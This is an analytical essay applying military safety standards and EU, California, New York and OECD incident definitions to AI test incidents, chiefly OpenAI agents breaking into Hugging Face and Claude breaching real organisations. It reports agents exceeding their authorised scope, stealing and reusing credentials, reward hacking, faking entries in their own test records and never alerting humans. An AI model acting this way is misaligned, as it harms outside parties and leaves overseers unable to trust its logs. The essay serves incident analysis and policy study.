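In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as searching for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's report gives the same motive. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were mainly looking for information about the program that would score their work. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model identified information about the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 per cent, and test solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. This split is only a rough guide, because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and most of the 100 agents showed an interest in both kinds of information.

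Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from using this method because they expected the scorer to check their records and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. OpenAI had not set up that check, so a calculated flag would have passed. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around the nonexistent check, and by 13 July they had still found no general way to do so. They were very effective at breaking in, but the break-ins did little to raise their scores.

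### The definitions, line by line

The table applies MIL-STD-882E's definitions of hazard and mishap from OpenAI's standpoint, as the owner of the system.

| Part of the definitions | The Hugging Face break-in | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A real or potential condition | Agents able to escape from a flawed test environment | Yes |
| An unplanned event | OpenAI planned attacks on test programs, not on another company. | Yes |
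| Unintentional harm | OpenAI wanted no harm to Hugging Face. | Yes |
| Death, injury or occupational illness | None reported | No |
| Damage to or loss of equipment or property | Altered systems and copied data | Probably |
| Damage to the environment | None reported | No |

The second row depends on how narrowly an analyst defines the event. "Hacking during a test" would count as planned, because OpenAI planned for its agents to hack something. But the specific event that caused harm was the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI planned.

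The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they planned the break-in. If their intentions mattered, the event would count as planned and the copying of credentials as intended, because it was a means to a better score. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons avoids this problem by considering only what commanders and operators intended. Under the same rule, OpenAI's intention would be decisive, and a model's plan would be a cause of the mishap, much like a fault in a guidance system.

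The property row is the least certain because copied files may not count as a loss, as with espionage. But a system that an intruder has altered needs repair, and OpenAI had to rebuild a compromised cluster of its own after related activity by its agents. The break-in is therefore probably a mishap, because of the repair work rather than the stolen data.

### Stolen data in the severity table

Nobody died or fell ill, so only the monetary column of the severity table applies. If cleaning up after a break-in cost $300,000 (an invented figure), the severity would be 3, or Marginal. It would be 3 whether the agents copied nothing, one company's source code or a million people's medical records, because the repairs would cost the same. The standard counts fines, so a known fine for losing the medical records could raise the severity, but the score would then depend on how large a fine the regulator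 sets.

Copied credentials can also cause harm long after the break-in, much as a dud bomblet can long after an attack. Unlike a dud, which can explode only once, a key can be copied and reused by any number of people. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the company's package store, and used them to regain administrator access. A cost estimate made on 13 July would not have included this later access.

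The table does not cover loss of trust. Hugging Face's customers have to decide whether to keep private data there, and its chief executive said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, which may have limited the damage between the two companies. OpenAI also has less reason to trust its own evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious trials, and they could not rule out subtler ones. If agents can alter the records of their own tests, a company that uses those records to decide on safeguards has a serious problem.

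The probability level is also hard to assign. If 700 agents out of between 20,000 and 90,000 joined the attack, the rate was between 0.8 and 3.5 per cent, which is level C or B. With severity 3, the risk is Medium or Serious, and a programme manager could accept a Medium risk without higher approval. Using this rate as the probability also assumes that the agents acted independently, which they did not. Once one agent had confirmed a way into Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90. A test with ten agents might have shown no danger, because the danger grew with the number of agents that could share a discovery.

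A buyer could add rows for confidential data to the table, as the Air Force added mission loss for satellites. The rows could grade a loss by how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it, for example by changing a stolen password. Loss of trust would be harder to grade, and an analyst might do better to list it as a loss without a number, as STPA allows.

### Whether anything malfunctioned

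If a malfunction is a departure from specified behaviour, the answer differs between components.

| Component | Specified behaviour | Actual behaviour | Malfunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package store | Supply software to agents | Its security flaws gave agents a route to the internet. | Yes |
| Test tasks | Have a solution that uses the named flaw | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898. | Yes, if a task is impossible |
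| Alarms | Alert staff to suspicious activity | They alerted staff on 27 June and 5 July. | No |
| Model | Use only the named flaw | It attacked other systems. | Yes, judged by its instructions |

The model's behaviour is less clearly a malfunction when judged by its training. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. A model may break its instructions while doing what its rewards encouraged, so "working as designed" can mean several things, as it can for an autonomous weapon.

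One explanation for the incident is therefore a badly specified objective. Agents that had no legitimate way to succeed evidently looked for another way. The 198 tasks that no model had solved make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

However, the written instructions clearly told the agents to use only the named flaw and warned that other methods would fail. Some agents recorded that they understood this, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Any fault in the objective lay more in the impossible tasks and the training rewards than in the wording.

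Containment also failed, despite warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of them and failed to act on others. After the alarm on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package store. It fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents got out by another route the next day. Under MIL-STD-882E, findings like these would call for a new formal risk acceptance, and advice from on-call staff would not be enough.

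The model's disposition is the best-supported explanation for why the agents attacked; the failure of containment doesn't explain it, though better containment would have protected Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. They found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI also found that attempts to exploit the surrounding systems became more common during one of the model's training runs.

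A model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task depends heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut this tendency by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold cut, applied evenly to the July attack, would still have left about seven attacking agents, and in that attack one agent was enough to find a way in for the others.

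The independent evidence on disposition also has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, though agents running on that model had joined the attack. Their agreed scope excluded how training produced the behaviour, so that part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's own account. In late July, before the investigation began, METR urged AI companies to examine how the "motives" behind such incidents arise from training, ideally by letting independent researchers do the work, The Decoder reported.

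The evidence points to a disposition that training rewards probably strengthened. The agents acted on it when given impossible tasks, and weak containment allowed them to harm an outsider. OpenAI describes this as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It is fair to call the scale of the attack unexpected, but harder to accept that the events were rare, because OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards since May.

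### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

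| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | Took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and took a security firm's credentials | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Response to signs that the target was real | Continued | Concluded that it was still in a simulation | Stopped |

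Anthropic did not plan any of the three events or intend the harm. The same is true of Claude for much of the time, because it treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Like the autonomous weapon that destroyed a captured tank, it mistakenly attacked something that fitted its description of a target. At Hugging Face, by contrast, many agents had identified the target as real and outside their task.

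Anthropic classifies the breaches as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and set-up around the model. This classification is persuasive for the research model, which stopped on its own, although Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 falls between the two. Early in its run it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic concedes that this conduct fell short and plans more training on it.

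OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the case as a malfunction of the models caused by misconfiguration. The misconfiguration is better described as a malfunction of the test environment, which had internet access when it was supposed to have none.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, or level D. That figure is weak evidence of Claude's disposition, because in most runs the model may never have had a chance to reach a real system. A useful rate would include only the runs in which it had that chance.

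### What the companies changed

OpenAI classified its incident as "misaligned behavior", specifically reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. In a shorter summary, it called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI put more of the blame on its model than Anthropic did on its own. That difference fits the evidence in the two cases, though each company was judging itself.

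OpenAI's changes cover most of the levels in the standard's order of precedence for mitigation. OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and stopped all training and use of the research model, which removes that source of danger. It is also changing how it trains later models and setting thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training. It is adding two independent layers of network isolation, which are engineered features. Their independence matters because the agents had used the package store, a permitted service, to get around the block on internet access.

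The next class of measure is warning devices. OpenAI has expanded its use of programs that read a model's reasoning and alert staff, and says its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. It has also changed its procedures, so staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI is also settling in advance who may stop a test, because this kind of model behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

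Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor test records continuously and check outside suppliers more strictly. According to the OECD entry, it also temporarily halted some AI training. Anthropic thinks that simply telling the model exactly which systems it may attack might have prevented the breaches. That could well have worked for Claude, which mostly treated the test as a simulation, but OpenAI's agents ignored a clear limit in their instructions.

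## What AI laws count as an incident

OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face misaligned behaviour, while Anthropic blamed its own breaches mostly on the test set-up. Whether a developer has to report such an event to a government depends on definitions that lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written since 2024, not on how the developer explains it. None of these definitions requires that the system malfunctioned or that the harm was unintentional. Where they exclude a weapon's intended effect, they do so by exempting certain users or purposes.

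### "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper also reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

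In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission (2025) infers from the "or" in the AI Act's phrase "incident or malfunctioning" that a malfunction is not itself an incident. It contrasts this with the EU regulation on medical devices, where "incident" includes malfunctions. The draft's examples, as listed in Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, are all cases of a system doing something wrong: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour.

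The Act does not define "incident" separately, so it is less clear what the word adds. The Commission's draft cites the OECD's usage, in which an incident is an event where the "development or use" of an AI system results in actual harm. On that reading, a system that works perfectly can be part of a serious incident, even when a criminal is using it. This wider reading is probably better, because the Act includes indirect causes and *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* says the EU seeks alignment with the OECD's work. A developer could still object that an incident "of an AI system" has to lie in the system's own behaviour.

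Article 3(49) does not refer to a plan or an intention. If an employer sets a recruitment system to reject women, both the system's behavior and the harm are intended, but the result can still infringe fundamental rights.

The Act has two reporting duties that use this definition. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the draft guidance covers only one of them, Article 73, which applies to high-risk systems such as those used in recruitment. Article 73 was due to start in August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an amending law in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, so Article 73 probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

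Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025. The Code sets a deadline for each kind of event, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these deadlines as follows.

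| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The second row matches none of the four results in Article 3(49). A voluntary code can't broaden a statute, so a developer might argue that a break-in is reportable only if it also causes one of those results. But a developer that has signed the Code would find it awkward to ignore a deadline written for such events.

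The Code also uses a category that the Act lacks, the "near miss". Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that three of the Code's measures refer to near misses. Developers have to consider them when identifying risks, and may have to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model after one occurs. They don't have to report near misses to the Commission.

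Two recent cases show how uncertain the reporting threshold is. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis, a compliance consultant, doubts that the Act required this report, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and a wiki full of agents' messages is hardly serious harm to property. He thinks a recital in the Code, under which a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", makes it easier for companies to report doubtful cases. The Commission did not say which article OpenAI had filed under, so OpenAI may not have thought the law required the report.

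### "Catastrophic risk" in California

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It builds its definition of an incident partly on a definition of risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

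- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A "critical safety incident", which the developer has to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, is any of four events:

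- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

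If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Only the last of the four categories can occur without harm. Amendments narrowed some of the categories to events that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The theft of a model's weights is therefore not a critical safety incident in California if it has not yet hurt anyone. Under the European Code, the developer has five days to report the theft.

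California law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable, whereas foreseeing a harm might exclude it from MIL-STD-882E's definition of a mishap.

Intention does matter for the list of crimes, because murder and theft both depend on a person's state of mind. A lawyer who applies the second item to an AI agent has to imagine a human doing the same thing and ask what that human would have intended. For example, an agent might move money out of an account because it misread an invoice, and a human who made the same mistake would not be a thief. SB 53 does not specify whether a lawyer should infer the imagined human's intention from the agent's recorded reasoning or only from its actions.

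The definition covers misuse unevenly. Expert help with a biological weapon counts even if a terrorist closely supervises the model, but a cyberattack counts under the second item only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. People chose the targets and approved the main steps in the GTG-1002 campaign, so it would probably not count even if it had caused more than $1 billion in damage.

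### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original definitions with California's, almost word for word, but New York's reporting deadline is shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred.

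The 2025 text, still on the New York State Senate's site, defined "safety incident" differently. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use. None of these had to hurt anyone, but each had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That definition was better suited to incidents like the break-ins during tests, which caused little physical damage but revealed much about the models. The amendments brought New York into line with California, so companies now have one definition to follow instead of two, but the state will learn of fewer warning signs.

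New York also lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A company whose customer built a weapon could therefore blame the customer if the state sued, but the company would still have to report the incident.

### The OECD's definition

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), which creates no legal duties, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms resemble the EU's, but they need not be serious, and they also include harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

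The OECD's definition covers the "use" of an AI system as well as its "malfunction", so it includes systems that work as intended. It also has no exception for armed forces. If an AI system guides a missile to an enemy tank and the strike kills three soldiers, the system's use has directly led to injury, and the strike is an AI incident under the definition's wording. The definition may not have been written with combat in mind, but it is the only one compared here that would count a weapon's intended effect.

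The OECD's explainer *Name it to tame it* defines an AI hazard as an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful, whereas MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a condition. Under the OECD's definition, an agent's failed attempt to break into a hospital's network is a hazard. A system safety engineer would call the attempt a near miss and the agent's ability to reach the network the hazard.

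The table puts the same four questions to each definition.

| Definition | Needs a malfunction? | Must anyone have not intended the harm? | Covers deliberate misuse by a user? | Exempts government or military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | No | No | Probably | Yes, systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| California catastrophic risk | No | No, but some acts depend on a hypothetical human's intention | Yes for weapons of mass destruction, partly for cyberattacks | Yes, lawful federal activity |
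| California critical safety incident | No | No | Partly, through catastrophic risk and stolen weights | Only where it depends on catastrophic risk |
| New York, both terms | No | As in California | As in California | As in California, and government bodies are not "developers" |
| OECD AI incident | No | No | Yes | No |

### What the government and military exemptions remove

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exclusion by amendment, according to the California State Assembly. New York's act has the same exclusion. It also defines a "person" as an individual or a non-governmental body, so a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would not be a developer under that act.

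The EU exclusion depends on a system's purpose. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2 of the Act with the July amendments marked. The article covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Its third paragraph excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. A recital adds that a system with both a military and a civilian purpose remains covered. The third paragraph mentions systems but not general-purpose models, so a developer's duty under Article 55 may continue when one of its customers is an army.

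Both exemptions cover a weapon's intended effect, but neither has the same boundary as the definitions in MIL-STD-882E. The examples below assume that AI software with no civilian use controls the attack.

| Event | Mishap under MIL-STD-882E? | Within SB 53's exemption? | Within the EU exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US forces lawfully kill 60 enemy soldiers. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same strike kills a family next door. | Probably | Yes | Yes |
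| The weapon mistakes an allied convoy for the enemy and kills 60 soldiers. | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A US agency unlawfully attacks a power grid and kills 60 people, as it intended. | No | No | Yes |
| French forces lawfully kill 60 enemy soldiers. | No | No | Yes |

MIL-STD-882E distinguishes intended from unintended deaths within a single strike. The two laws exclude military activity entirely, including accidents. In the European Union, this leaves each member state's armed forces to run their own safety process, and the reports that the Act requires don't show how often military AI kills the wrong people.

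SB 53's exemption changes little for lawful strikes in combat. A soldier who lawfully kills an enemy does not commit murder, so the strike would not meet the murder test even without the exemption. The exemption matters more for cyberattacks, which count whether or not they are crimes, and for weapons of mass destruction. A federal laboratory that lawfully used a frontier model to help design a nuclear warhead would be getting expert-level help to create a nuclear weapon, and without the exemption the developer might have to treat that work as a source of catastrophic risk.

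The exemption also applies only to catastrophic risk. Loss of control that causes a death is a separate kind of critical safety incident, with no exception for federal users. If the attack on the allied convoy happened because operators had lost control of the software, the developer would still have to report the attack.

The term "lawful" is hard for a developer to apply. The developer has 15 days to report and may know little about a secret operation, and lawyers can argue for years about whether a strike was legal. The intention test in MIL-STD-882E is easier to apply in this respect, because the forces that carried out a strike know what they were trying to do.

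### Two invented incidents

In the first incident, a man asks a chatbot that runs on a frontier model about a poison. The chatbot answers correctly, and he uses the answer to kill his uncle.

In the second, a shop owner asks an AI agent to move his website to a shared server. The agent finds the server full, deletes another firm's customer records to make room, and finishes the move. The other firm spends $2 million rebuilding its records.

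| Definition | The poisoner | The deleted records |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E mishap, from the developer's standpoint | Yes | Probably, with severity 2 |
| EU serious incident | Probably | Unclear |
| California and New York critical safety incident | No | No |
| OECD AI incident | Yes | Yes |

The poisoning probably meets the EU definition because the answer indirectly led to a death. The developer could argue that the model did not lead to the death, since the man would have found the same facts in a library. The Act has no rule on this, but California and New York exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

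In those two states, the case would not count as an incident, because one death is far below the threshold. If the man had poisoned a reservoir and killed 60 people, the developer would have to decide whether the answer was expert-level help, whether the poison was a chemical weapon and whether the information was already public.

The deletion of the records is easier to classify as an accident, but it is harder to tell whether the laws cover it. Under the EU Act, it is unclear whether a firm's data is property and whether a $2 million loss is serious. If the records contained personal data, their loss might also infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The California and New York laws expressly include intangible property, so the data counts as property, but the loss is one five-hundredth of their $1 billion threshold.

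The answer in California could be different if the records belonged to a clinic and a patient died because a doctor could not see her allergies. SB 53's "loss of control of a frontier model causing death" might then apply, but the law does not define loss of control. The owner of the records would say that he never authorised the deletion. The developer could answer that the agent remained under control throughout, did its task and would have stopped if anyone had told it to. The captured tank raised the same problem for autonomous weapons.

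### Malicious use and malfunctions

California's legislators wrote in their findings that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", a phrase New York's legislators left out of their version. Both terms are also headings in the International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* paraphrases the report's three categories. Malicious use means intentionally using AI to cause harm. Malfunctions occur when systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters. Systemic risks are broader harms to society from widespread use of AI. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks under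 malicious use, unreliable systems and possible loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks.

This division has a clear advantage over a search for faults because it treats harm from a working model as a risk in its own right. It also defines malicious use by the user's intention, whereas MIL-STD-882E leaves open whose intention counts. The division helps match problems with remedies, too. A developer can limit malicious use by vetting customers and closing accounts, but neither measure would have saved the deleted records.

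Some incidents belong under both headings. If an agent reads a web page, follows instructions that an attacker hid there, and deletes its owner's files, the attacker has used AI maliciously and the agent has operated outside its intended parameters. A database that files each such incident under only one heading will undercount the other.

"Malfunction" also has to cover very different events, such as a chatbot inventing a court case and an agent evading its operators. Neither is what the developers intended, but the chatbot is unreliable, while the agent may be highly capable and have no broken part. More capability tends to reduce the first problem and may worsen the second, so an official who saw only that total malfunctions were falling could miss a rise in the more dangerous kind.

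Other harms fit neither heading. Suppose a farmer asks a model how to clear weeds from a ditch, follows its correct advice, and kills the fish in his neighbour's pond. He meant no harm, the model did not fail, and one pond is not a systemic risk. The case resembles that of the howitzer that injures its crew during planned firing. Lawful force is also hard to classify, since a government that uses AI to kill enemy soldiers intends the harm but would not call its use malicious.

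These gaps matter less in a review of evidence than they would in a statute. *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A reader can also discuss an awkward case under two headings. A reporting law that covered only "malicious use" and "malfunctions" would give the farmer's supplier a good argument that it had nothing to report. The OECD's wording, "development, use or malfunction", avoids this problem because it does not depend on why anyone used the system.
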